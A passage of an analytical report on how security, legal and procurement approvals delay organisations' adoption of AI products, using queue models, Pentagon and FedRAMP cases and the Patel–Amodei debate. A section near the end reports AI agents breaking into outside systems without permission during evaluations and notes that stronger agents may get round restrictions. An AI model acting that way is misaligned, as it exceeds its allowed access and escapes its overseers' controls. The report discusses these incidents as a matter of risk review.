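### A few months matter more when use grows quickly

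Even a small share of the delay can have a noticeable effect if use is growing fast. Suppose the volume of AI use would grow tenfold a year without approval steps, and that the steps postpone every new use by d years. After t years, use would be

10^(t − d) = 10^t / 10^d

When use grows tenfold a year, a three-month delay (d = 0.25) divides use at any given moment by about 1.8, because 10^0.25 ≈ 1.78. A six-month delay divides it by about 3.2. The growth rate stays the same, and use reaches every level exactly three or six months late. Steffen says that after a four-month delay on a single project, a company may launch a system planned around models that are already out of date.

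Tenfold growth is an assumption about how much work people give to AI, and the number of users grows far more slowly. Allen reports that the share of US workers using generative AI at work rose by 31% in the year to November 2025, and that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September. At those rates, a three-month delay lowers the number of users by a factor of 1.07 to 1.14, and a six-month delay by a factor of 1.14 to 1.30.

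By contrast, a limit on how many requests reviewers can handle turns exponential growth in approved uses into linear growth. Suppose a company's security team can review 50 AI requests a year, and receives 50 in the first year and 500 in the second. By the end of the second year, 450 requests are waiting, which is nine years of work at the same pace. Approved uses grow by only 50 a year, however fast demand rises. FedRAMP's backlog was a milder form of the same problem.

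The volume of use can grow much faster than the number of requests. A single approval can cover 10,000 employees, who can all use the product more each month without asking again. Limited review capacity matters most when every new use needs its own review, as it might with agents that get access to one system after another.

A fixed delay can also slow growth if organisations copy each other. Suppose companies ask for AI only after they see others using it. Each existing use then leads to new requests at a rate r, and each request takes d years to approve. The growth rate g satisfies

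g = r × e^(−g × d)

If demand came only from imitation and use would grow tenfold a year without delays (r ≈ 2.30), three months of approval would cut growth to about 4.8-fold a year, and six months to about 3.5-fold. New models and lower prices also create demand, so a fixed delay probably slows growth by less than this, and possibly not at all.

### Comparison with electrification

Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity statistics. A nine-month approval would be less than 2% of that time, and even five of them would total less than four years. If AI takes as long as electricity did, the approval steps can explain very little of the delay.

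AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, because factories had to install motors and wiring and cities had to build power stations, whereas most offices already have computers and an internet connection. The share of British firms with at least ten staff that use AI rose from around 12% to around 35% in less than three years. If the total delay is shorter, approval steps of the same length make up a larger share of it.

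However, economic benefit can come years after firms start using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The electricity figure concerns productivity, so it is more comparable to this finding than to the British one. If the total delay were measured up to the point where AI visibly raises productivity, the share due to approval would be the lowest in the table or lower still.

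### A range for the share

The approval steps probably account for 10 to 35% of the delay when an organisation adopts an AI product. The middle estimate is about 20%, which corresponds to six months of approval before a two-year rollout. The share could be close to zero for a company that switches on a new model under an existing cloud contract, with its data permissions already in order. It could exceed 40% for a hospital that needs a series of separate permissions to use patient records.

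The range is a judgement based on weak data. The approval times come mostly from vendors' surveys, and the rollout times are assumptions. Some of the approval time depends on capability, such as the time spent on a product's inaccurate answers, so only part of the share is independent of capability.

Calling these steps "a large part" of the total delay is therefore too strong for a typical organisation, although several months can still matter a lot when use is growing quickly. Large companies probably already have the records that would narrow the range. Their purchasing systems log the date of each request and approval, and their AI suppliers can count how many employees use the product each week.

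## Whether better AI can do the approval work faster

AI tools can take over much of the reading, drafting and checking in an approval, so the fourth premise, that better AI cannot carry out the approval steps faster, is too strong. But that work is often a small part of an approval, and the total time saved depends mostly on what happens to the queue, the fixed waiting periods and the final decision.

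### Reading, drafting and checking

Suppose the supplier of the sales assistant receives a security questionnaire with 300 questions. An AI tool can search the supplier's policies and past answers, draft replies and flag the questions it found nothing about. An employee who needs five minutes to answer each question from scratch would spend 25 hours on the questionnaire, but only five hours if checking each draft takes one minute. With a more reliable model, the employee might check only a sample of the drafts.

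For an audit, software can match the personnel system's list of departed employees to the dates their accounts were closed and report any discrepancies. This is mostly ordinary programming. A language model helps when the records are messy, for example when a manager allowed an exception in an email.

In a contract review, the buyer's lawyers can write down what they want on each term, what they would settle for and what they would refuse. A model then compares the supplier's draft with this list and proposes changes. It might flag that a clause on usage statistics in an annex undoes the supplier's promise not to train on customer data. The supplier still has to agree to any changes.

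Security teams already use programs that scan code for known kinds of flaws or run it with hostile inputs. AI can add to these tools by finding flaws that involve several parts of a program, ranking them and suggesting repairs. Better models probably help more here than with questionnaires, because finding the harder flaws takes reasoning.

A model can also read thousands of files and suggest which ones are sensitive, although their owners still have to decide who should see them. The US defence department began a pilot of this kind in October 2026, using AI to help manage the classification of military information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). According to the memo behind the pilot, outdated procedures are to blame for "dysfunction".

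How much time better AI could save depends on how much of the delay was spent on work. New Zealand researchers waited an average of 304 days for government data, but a tool that instantly did all of their own recorded work would have saved less than a day per request. Speeding up the agencies' work might save more.

### What remains of a 100-day approval

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total allows. If a fraction p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

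1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose an approval takes 100 days, of which 20 are spent on work. If AI makes the work ten times faster, those 20 days become two and the approval takes 82 days, which is only 1.22 times faster. Even if the work took no time, the approval would still take 80 days, so it matters fairly little whether AI makes the work five times faster or fifty.

However, faster reviewers also get through their queue sooner. Suppose the other 80 days consist of 50 days of queueing, 20 of fixed waiting and 10 of decision time. In a simple model with one reviewer, in which requests arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length, the average wait is

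wait = S × u / (1 − u)

where S is the average length of a review and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time and needs about 5.6 days per review produces a wait of 50 days. If the reviews become ten times faster and the number of requests stays the same, the reviewer is busy only 9% of the time and the wait falls to well under a day.

| | Today | Work ten times faster | Queue shrinks too |
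|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 20 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Queueing time | 50 days | 50 days | About 0 |
| Fixed waiting period | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Decision time | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Total | 100 days | 82 days | 32 days |

Most of the time saved is time spent waiting in the queue. If a six-month approval shrank in the same proportion, routine use would begin about four months earlier, a noticeable part of a 30-month adoption delay.

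The last column is optimistic in one respect, because some requests wait for a meeting rather than for a busy reviewer. If a review board meets once a month, a request that arrives at a random time waits about 15 days on average, however quickly the members read. To shorten that wait, the board would have to meet more often or let its chair approve more requests alone.

### Software Fast Track

The US Department of Defense promised to approve software with almost no waiting on people. Its existing process for letting software onto its networks took "months or years", according to Waterman (2025) in *Air and Space Forces Magazine*. On 24 April 2025 Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, signed a memo creating the Software Fast Track programme. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon program to speed up software acquisition* (2025) gives 1 May as the launch date, while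 AFCEA's *SWFT Initiative Makes Progress, Collects Information From Industry* gives 1 June as the official start.

Under the original plan, a vendor would submit lists of the components in the test version of its software and the version in use, plus a list from a third party. AI tools would analyse the lists. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July* quotes Arrington as saying that if everything met the requirements, "we won't have to wait on a human to review it".

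The memo allowed 90 days to develop a framework and a plan to carry it out. It also called for risk determinations led by the federal government, according to the Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025). In mid-2025 officials still expected to draft the framework by the end of July. In December Arrington published a summary of industry's feedback to the department, Collins (2025) reported in *SWFT Industry Feedback Highlight Challenges, Opportunities in Pentagon’s Software Security Initiative*.

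The summary drew on more than 400 responses and set out three main elements: common security requirements, assessment by outside firms, and AI to handle repetitive compliance tasks. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* describes the outside assessors as a remaining bottleneck, because they have to be independent and technically able, and those who examine classified software also need security clearances. A vendor whose documents pass an AI check in minutes could still wait for a cleared assessor.

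Parts of the idea became department-wide policy on 8 September 2026, when the instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect. It was issued by the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The instruction doesn't mention Software Fast Track, but it requires machine-readable evidence for all software on the department's networks. Officials must also accept standard evidence that another part of the department has produced, which avoids repeating an assessment. This could save a lot of time even without better AI.

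The instruction still keeps people in the process. Automation provides only "a portion" of the evidence, and development teams must plan periodic, independent government security tests. For cloud services, including most AI assistants, an authorizing official issues the authority to operate.

The rules also bar staff from entering the department's non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. A better model therefore cannot help reviewers with much of their work until it has passed a review.

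The Army has its own project, Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026. A vendor submits its code to an isolated environment, and automated checks report what needs fixing. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* that officials want to assess and accredit code in minutes instead of months, without lowering the security requirements. Vendors can use Gatekeeper before they have a contract, so the security work no longer has to hold up the purchase.

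At launch, however, vendors needed a defence department access card to log in, which excluded many of the newcomers the project is meant to help. The Army planned to open access through a public sign-on service by mid-November. The project also had not yet added frontier AI models, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). The Army wants the models to strengthen its existing security tools, combine their reports and help decide what to fix first. The launch is therefore evidence of what automation can do, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a better model. The goal of finishing in minutes also covers only the code, since a programme manager still has to choose the software and buy it.

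Gatekeeper opened 18 months after Arrington's memo. AI models improved greatly in that time, so model quality probably wasn't the main obstacle. The department had to consult suppliers, settle its requirements and decide whose evidence officials would accept. DevX reported that Arrington had hoped the authority to operate would be "something I never hear about again" by the following year. In October 2026 the Army's acting chief information officer, Gabe Chiulli, said that some Army organisations wouldn't talk to a vendor without an authority to operate.

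### Replacing a waiting period with evidence

Some fixed waiting periods, such as the EU standstill, exist to give people time, so a ministry can't sign a contract early even if everyone has used AI to review the documents faster. If lawmakers decided that bidders now need less time, they would have to change the law to shorten the wait.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects a similar problem in health care. In the interview *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), recorded in March 2025, he predicted that AI would meet some of its strongest legal obstacles there, because the standards for handling personal data would probably have to change. He added that these standards had been very hard to update.

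The case for a fixed period is weaker when its purpose is to collect evidence, as with the months of records behind a SOC 2 Type II report. What the auditor needs is a number of occasions on which a safeguard could have failed. If a safeguard works n times out of n and the occasions are independent, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Suppose five people leave a start-up in six months and it closes all their accounts on time. The true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, so the long wait has produced rather weak evidence. By contrast, a program could try to open encrypted files without permission 3,000 times in an afternoon. If none of the attempts succeeded, the plausible failure rate of the protection would be at most 0.1%.

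This is a good argument for replacing some observation periods with tests, but not all of them. Three thousand attempts in one afternoon are not really independent, because an update next week could break the encryption for all of them. Continuous checking deals with that problem by repeating the test after every change, but it still can't show in an afternoon whether managers remember to report departures, because the auditor has to wait for people to leave.

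The defence department wants to move toward continuous authorization, in which an approval stays valid as long as fresh evidence meets the standard. Arrington described an authority to operate as a snapshot of software that keeps changing. *Software Acquisition*, guidance from the department's acquisition university (DAU), calls for automated security tests and continuous monitoring to support continuous authorization wherever practicable, with extra testing where appropriate in coordination with the authorizing official. Better AI can make the tests more thorough, but the official or the standard-setter has to agree that they can replace the wait.

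### Who answers for the risk

An AI tool can summarise the evidence for a decision, estimate the risks and recommend an answer. But if a company approves an AI sales assistant that then leaks one customer's prices to another, the customer will want to know who approved it, and the company can't discipline the tool that recommended it. A manager who expects to answer that question may want time to read the evidence or consult a colleague, even if the recommendation arrived in seconds.

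The defence department's rules explicitly hold developers fully accountable for AI-written code, which the department treats as "unverified input", Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. A person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. AI may write such a change faster, but the reviewer still has to understand it well enough to approve it.

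Organisations can reduce decision time by setting approval criteria in advance. An official could approve every low-risk service that passes a named set of tests, and would then be accountable for the rule instead of each product. Arrington's plan for approval without a human reviewer would have worked in roughly this way. The official would need to trust the tests, and might trust a more capable testing tool more. Better AI could therefore reduce decision time, but only after an institution changes its rules.

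Contracts raise a slightly different problem, because the people involved may prefer to deal with each other. Clark said in the same interview that Anthropic did not yet send its model Claude to sell Claude, even though the model could probably write the sales text. Clark said that "people want to do commerce with other people" and expected human representatives to keep making the deals for large automated organisations.

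This is one executive's opinion from early 2025, and the word "yet" leaves room for change. A preference for meeting in person also limits speed less than it may appear to. Two lawyers who want to settle a contract in person can still have AI tools compare the drafts overnight, and may then need one meeting instead of four, though they would still have to schedule it.

### More requests and more paperwork

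The 32-day approval in the earlier example depends on the number of requests staying the same. But AI also makes requests less work to produce. A department that once spent a week on a business case could draft five in a day, and a start-up could apply for certifications it once considered too much trouble.

Suppose AI makes the reviewer in the example only twice as fast, because the reviewer still has to check the tool's findings. The same formula then gives these average waits:

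| Number of requests | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 days |
| 1.5 times as many | 6 days |
| Twice as many | 25 days |
| 2.2 times as many | 275 days |
| More than 2.22 times as many | Grows without limit |

The original wait was 50 days, so the organisation is still better off if requests double, but a slightly larger increase makes the wait far longer than it was before anyone had AI. The exact figures depend on the simple model, and in practice some applicants would give up long before day 275. Waits typically rise this suddenly when reviewers have almost no spare time.

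In FedRAMP's first 20x pilot, half of the suppliers with automated evidence were left waiting for a reviewer. Automation was only one reason demand for reviews was high, because the pilot had also dropped the sponsor requirement.

Reviews can also get longer if suppliers have more to submit. Companies that responded to the Pentagon's questions about Software Fast Track considered component lists essential, but warned that there would be too much data to manage without automation. Modern software can contain thousands of components, and a reviewer who once received no list might now receive three. AI can read them all, but some of the time it saves is then spent on documents that the old process didn't use.

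Faster approval may also move the queue to the programme managers who choose among the approved products. If Gatekeeper clears ten times as many products, they will have ten times as many to compare and no extra time to do it. An organisation can prevent some of this by changing its rules to charge for applications, limit how many each department may file, or automatically reject incomplete ones.

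### When a certificate becomes cheap

A security certificate is useful to a buyer only if secure suppliers are more likely to have one. They are, partly because a company that already runs its systems carefully can document them easily, while a careless one has to improve first or give up. If AI can write convincing policies and reports for either company, the certificate may no longer help buyers tell them apart.

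Suppose 70 out of 100 suppliers are secure. When certification takes effort, 90% of the secure suppliers and 20% of the others obtain it. That makes 63 secure and 6 insecure suppliers with certificates, so a buyer who sees a certificate can be about 91% confident that the supplier is secure. If easier paperwork means that every secure supplier and 80% of the others obtain certificates, the numbers become 70 and 24. The buyer's confidence falls to about 74%, hardly more than the 70% without any certificate.

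An approval can be a poor guide to a product's security even when no AI is involved, as the case of Microsoft's GCC High suggests. The government's reviewers said they lacked confidence in the product's security, and FedRAMP authorised it anyway. An agency that saw only the authorisation would have learned little about that doubt. Auditors also have an incentive to be lenient when the supplier chooses and pays them, and AI-written evidence could make leniency harder to detect.

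Whether a security certificate becomes less reliable when it takes less work to get depends on which work was automated. An automated check of the supplier's encryption takes less work than a written description and is better evidence. If a model writes a policy that no employee has read, the document improves but the supplier's security practices do not. A buyer can tell the difference by asking for evidence from the running system, or by having somebody with no stake in the result try to break in. These tests take time to arrange, so buyers who stop trusting certificates will spend some of the time they saved on their own reviews.

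## Whether a more powerful product is approved faster or slower

The argument's second premise is that a product's quality does not affect how long approval takes. But buyers might approve a very useful product faster, or they might examine a powerful one for longer because it could do more damage. Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that a good enough product would face hardly any delay.

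### Patel's comparison with hiring

Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies were getting so little value from AI outside software development because the models couldn't do most of the work. Patel calls the common explanation, that new technology takes a long time to spread, "cope", meaning a comforting excuse.

The argument for faster approval rests on a comparison with hiring. An employer can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. Economists call this a lemons market, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about. Companies hire anyway because people are worth the trouble. An AI with a person's abilities would be much easier to bring in. It could read the company's files and messages in minutes and pick up what other copies had already learned there. Once a company had vetted one copy, it could start as many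 more as it liked without wondering whether they were any good.

Patel argues that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on such a system if it existed, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions in wages. Patel estimates that AI developers' revenue in late 2025 was about four orders of magnitude lower, and concludes that the models lack something important, probably the ability to learn on the job. In one example, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher said that training a model for this would be easy, but each lab prepares its slides differently, and a person can learn hundreds of such small tasks without a special training programme for each.

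Patel builds on a passage by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. When people say that new technologies take a long time to enter the economy, Byrnes asks how skilled, experienced and "entrepreneurial immigrant humans manage to integrate into the economy immediately". Whatever the answer is, he says, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do the same. Electric motors spread slowly because somebody had to redesign each factory around them, but an immigrant engineer looks for openings without waiting for a company to redesign itself.

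Byrnes's *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* is about AGI, which did not exist when it was written. It defines AGI as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. It describes such a system as more like labour than capital, and predicts that a language model asked to run a company for years would fail. Patel applies the idea to the present, arguing that a capable enough AI would spread fast, and that since today's AI hasn't, it isn't capable enough.

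Even if that is right, approval may still delay the use of existing products. Suppose an assistant can do only a tenth of a job. Its buyer misses most of the possible value because the assistant can't do most of the job, and may also wait six months for approval to use it for the part it can do.

Patel's own experience is better evidence of missing capability. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel described years of trying to build tools for simple text tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models did a seven-out-of-ten job and didn't improve with feedback as an employee would, so Patel still hired people. The podcast has no procurement department, so approval can't be the explanation, but this also makes the example weak evidence about organizations that have one, such as banks.

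### Amodei's reply

In that interview, from February 2026, Amodei agreed that AI had not reached the level of AGI, but said that slow diffusion was real and not caused only by the models' limits. His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It is easy to set up, and developers at large companies have as much reason to use it as those at start-ups. Yet individual developers and young start-ups adopt it many months before, say, a large company that sells food. At the large company, the lawyers and the security and compliance teams have to approve it, and someone has to set up access for everybody. The company's leaders also have to decide that it is worth $50 million, explain this to managers two levels down and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers.

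Both buyers get the same model, so its quality can't directly explain why one of them takes months longer. Some of the gap could still depend on capability. A large company's code may be older and messier, and a better model might work well enough on it to convince the company's leaders sooner.

Amodei also said that many large companies found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual procurement process. They moved much faster than when Anthropic had tried to sell them its ordinary API, which lets a customer's own programs send requests to a model. Because the buyers were roughly the same, this account, if accurate, is direct evidence that approval time depends on the product's value.

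But many of these companies already used the API, so some may have had a contract with Anthropic and a finished security review by the time they wanted Claude Code. Managers had also had more time to get used to AI. Both would speed up a second purchase even if the product were no better than the first.

Amodei runs the company that sells Claude Code, and a chief executive might prefer to blame slow sales on customers' lawyers. A story about customers taking shortcuts to buy the product is also good advertising. But Amodei called Claude Code "not an infinitely compelling product" and expected the same to be true of far more powerful AI, neither of which helps sell it. Amodei didn't say how many companies took shortcuts or how much time they saved.

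Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how much approval delays can limit growth. By Amodei's account, it grew about tenfold a year, reaching $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to 10 billion in 2025. Companies can hardly have made their approvals ten times faster each year, so most of the growth must have come from better products and from approved customers using more. Approvals may still have been slow, because a fixed delay can postpone exponential growth without reducing its rate.

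Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI news, sided strongly with Amodei. He expects that AI use would keep growing even if all work on new frontier models stopped today. If missing capability explained slow adoption, use should soon level off instead. He predicts that people given ten years to adapt to the models of early 2026 would automate most of the tasks in white-collar computer work. He thinks the main obstacle to Claude Code is getting people to try it.

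This is a good reason to think slow adoption has causes other than the models' limits, but it doesn't settle the second premise. Use could keep growing after a pause because companies were finishing their reviews or because their staff were still learning. A delay that exists with today's model might have been shorter with a better one. For example, if people need two years to learn how to work around a model's mistakes, a model that made no mistakes would remove that delay.

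Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has made a similar argument, though not in reply to Patel. According to Microsoft's *AI at work redesign first then AI just works*, Mollick argued in *The Economist* that companies domesticate AI before it can do its best work. In this view, the main bottleneck is IT governance, risk-averse processes and the urge to fit AI into existing structures. Microsoft sells AI to companies, so it has an interest in attributing the bottleneck to something other than the product.

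Mollick also uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter by a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, gives the example of Claude Code users who found a way to produce finished programs without human intervention. These users already had the product, so the approval process had not held them back.

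### Whether an AI resembles a new employee

A company that hires an employee can rely on arrangements that other people made long ago. Employment law supplies many of the contract's terms. In most countries the employer is liable to outsiders for mistakes an employee makes at work, and insurers know how to price that risk. Former employers give references and universities confirm degrees. An employee who steals customer data risks dismissal, a lawsuit and perhaps prison.

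An AI system comes with much less assurance than an employee. Nobody can sue or imprison a model, however capable it is, and its developer usually caps its own liability. Test results and other customers' experience can partly replace a reference, but they may concern an older version. The company therefore has to rely on contract terms, tests and technical limits for some of the assurance that law and custom provide for an employee.

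For approval purposes, an AI product may be more like an outside call centre than an employee. Before a company lets a call centre read its customer records, it checks the supplier, negotiates liability and limits access, much as it does with an AI product. Companies routinely buy such services, but the first contract usually takes longer than hiring one person.

Patel's argument works better for the staff time per worker than for the delay before the first worker starts. If reviewing an AI product takes 400 hours of staff time and hiring a person takes 20, a company that needs 200 workers would spend 4,000 hours hiring people but only 400 reviewing the AI. But if the review lasts six months, the first copy of the AI starts only after that, while the first person might start after two months.

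One review can cover every copy of a model because the copies are the same, but this also means they share the same faults. Two hundred employees are unlikely to all fall for the same fraudulent email on the same morning, whereas 200 copies of a model might. That is a good reason to test the model more thoroughly than any single job applicant.

Skilled immigrants often need approval too. An excellent surgeon who moves to the United States can't operate without a licence, which has usually required passing exams and then repeating years of hospital training. Skill helps with the exams but doesn't shorten the training much. The immigrants who integrate fastest tend to work in jobs that need no licence or start their own businesses. If AI follows the same pattern, even a very capable system would spread quickly through software and marketing but slowly through hospitals.

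### The Pentagon's 30-day order

The US defence department has been more open than most buyers about wanting AI quickly. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI assistants, beginning with a version of Google's Gemini. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered it to become able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The order also let a board waive rules that aren't required by statute.

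The addition of ChatGPT is a test of how much this urgency helped. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the plan on 9 February. By mid-June the debut was expected within weeks, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, for unclassified work only and "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

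| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | OpenAI announces that ChatGPT will join GenAI.mil | 0 |
| 16 June | News report of a debut in early July | 127 |
| Early July | Expected debut | About 145 |
| 31 August | ChatGPT becomes available | 203 |

The 203 days are nearly seven times the order's 30, but the order's period begins when a developer releases a new model, whereas ChatGPT was a new product on the platform. A later model inside the approved version might go through much faster. Still, a well-known product with strong support from senior leaders took more than six months to reach a platform that was already running.

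The order may well have helped. The department's older process for approving software took months or years, so without the order ChatGPT might have arrived in 2027. Some of the 203 days may also have gone to OpenAI's engineering work, because the military uses a custom version. A board that can waive rules can remove a form or a duplicate review, but someone still has to run any security tests the department wants to keep.

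Grok, xAI's assistant, seems to have taken even longer. The department announced it in December 2025 and hoped to deploy it early in 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the rollout expanded the platform beyond Gemini by giving staff access to both ChatGPT and Grok.

Once an assistant was on the platform, use spread quickly. By early February, two months after GenAI.mil opened, more than a million of the roughly three million people with access had used it, by the department's count. If ChatGPT took another two months to reach a similar share of the staff, approval would account for about 203 of the 265 days since the announcement, or 77% of the delay. That is far above the 20% estimated for a typical organisation. But trying a chatbot once is much easier than making it part of a job, so approval's share of the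 delay before routine use would be lower.

Urgency also helps less when many requests are urgent. Suppose a security team completes ten reviews a month, has 50 requests waiting and takes urgent ones first. If five of the 50 are urgent, a new urgent request waits about half a month instead of five months. If 40 are urgent, it waits four months. A buyer can therefore get one AI product approved much sooner by treating it as urgent, but needs more reviewers or fewer checks to get many approved quickly.

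### An approval withdrawn

A supplier can lose an approval even if its product works well, as Anthropic did with the same department. Claude was already running on classified military networks when the two sides disagreed about the terms of use. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

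Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction against the government in an opinion that the AI newsletter *AI 162 visions of mythos* called "scathing".

The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model. A better model would not have resolved it and might have made it worse, because a customer that depends heavily on a model has more to lose if the supplier can refuse certain uses. A company that had built its work around Claude to sell to the government could face the adoption delay again with a different supplier.

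The same episode shows that a contract can move fast when both sides want it. Within about a day of the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI's chatbot for unclassified work, announced earlier that month, was still six months away. Political pressure seems to have shortened the negotiation far more than it shortened the technical work.

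### Why a stronger agent may need a longer review

A company tends to ask more of a better model, so a more powerful product often needs a broader approval than a weaker one. If an assistant writes good replies, the sales department will want it to send them, and then to change orders and issue refunds. Each of these tasks needs wider access, and write access needs rules that the company may not have.

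The expected loss from errors is roughly

expected loss = number of actions × error rate × average cost of an error

Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 emails a week and gets 2% of them wrong. A salesperson catches the mistakes, at a cost of about $1 each, so the expected loss is about $20 a week. A better model is wrong only 0.1% of the time, so the company lets it make 20,000 changes a week to customer orders. It also makes 20 mistakes a week, but nobody checks the changes first, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. The expected loss is now $1,000 a week, although the error rate is 20 times lower.

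A sensible security team would spend longer on the second case because of the wider access, which the company would not have considered giving the weaker model. If the better model only drafted emails, its expected loss would be $1 a week and it would need no more review than before. Whether a more capable model takes longer to approve therefore depends on whether the buyer keeps the use the same.

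A more capable agent can also add risk even when its access stays the same. A weak agent usually stops when a restriction blocks it, but a stronger one may find a way around it, so the reviewer can't assume that a restriction that held for the previous model will hold for the new one. Many organisations in the EMA survey had already deployed agents with restricted functions, and they can rely on those restrictions only as far as they have tested them.

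### After the break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several developers reported that their agents had entered outside systems without permission. During a security evaluation in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

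These incidents are relevant to a buyer's review, even though they happened in the developers' own tests and an ordinary customer would not ask its sales assistant to attack anything. The developers had believed that the agents couldn't reach outside systems, and buyers rely on the same sort of barrier when they give an agent limited access. A careful reviewer would now want to test the barrier, which takes longer than accepting a diagram of it.

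There is little public evidence that buyers have started doing this. Nobody seems to have published review times from before and after the summer of 2026. The largest example is evidence against it, since the defence department added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. ChatGPT missed its early July date, but most of early July had passed before the incident became known, and Tucker's account mentions only the security testing. FedRAMP also kept certifying AI services through the autumn.

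Regulators have reacted more visibly. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Australian government was preparing tougher rules after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These measures are aimed at developers, but they could eventually lengthen customers' reviews by adding things to check, or shorten them if customers can rely on a regulator's findings.

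The clearest new delay so far is at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause exists because the models have become more capable. It comes before release, so it isn't part of the adoption delay, and faster procurement by customers would not shorten it.

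### What is left of the second premise

The product's value to the buyer affects how long approval takes. Amodei's customers took shortcuts for a product they badly wanted, and the federal government has given AI services priority over other software. The size of the effect is unknown, and the ChatGPT case suggests that testing still takes months even under strong pressure. Better tools can also shorten the queue by helping reviewers work faster.

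The premise that these delays do not depend on model quality holds best for the quality of the product under review, as long as the buyer uses it for the same job with the same access. A better model would give reviewers fewer inaccurate answers and successful injection attacks to worry about, but it would change little about the supplier check, the contract terms or the decision about who may see which files. One exception is the Dutch review of Copilot, where inaccurate output was one of the main objections.

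Improving a product does not by itself make approval of a given use much faster. Approval times can still change, because buyers rarely keep the use the same. A company that gets a much better model may be able to let it draft emails the same week, under an existing permission, and then spend most of a year deciding whether to let the model pay invoices.

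## What happens when a large improvement is released all at once

If an AI developer releases a model far better than anything on the market, a company that already uses the developer's product may get it the same day without a new approval. Approval usually applies to a supplier or a service, so one approval can cover many versions of a model. The argument's first premise, that useful deployment must pass the approval steps, implies that every organisation will have to wait for the new model, so it may not hold for these existing customers.

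### New models in approved products

An upgrade in place is a new model delivered inside a product that the customer has already approved. Companies accept this for most software. Few, for example, review a web browser again each time it updates. Microsoft's Copilot provides several AI examples with known dates.

| Date | New model | Arrival in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Rollout began on the release day |
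| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Rollout began on the release day |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Same day as ChatGPT |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Available from this date |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | Added to the list of models users can choose |

Microsoft told administrators they didn't need to do anything for GPT-5, although it recommended informing users. Some users may not notice a change of model. Office Watch's *GPT 5.6 Arrives in Microsoft 365 Copilot* criticizes Copilot for replacing OpenAI's names for the three versions of GPT-5.6 with vague labels such as "Think Deeper".

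The supplier's own rollout can still take a little time. Microsoft expected GPT-5.2 to take some weeks to reach every user with a Copilot licence, and GPT-5.6's availability could depend on region and customer settings, according to Quartz. These waits are far shorter than a typical first approval.

A fast rollout has a drawback for customers that build their own agents. Microsoft automatically moved agents running on GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Some buyers demand contract terms that require notice of this kind of change.

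### A new developer inside an old product

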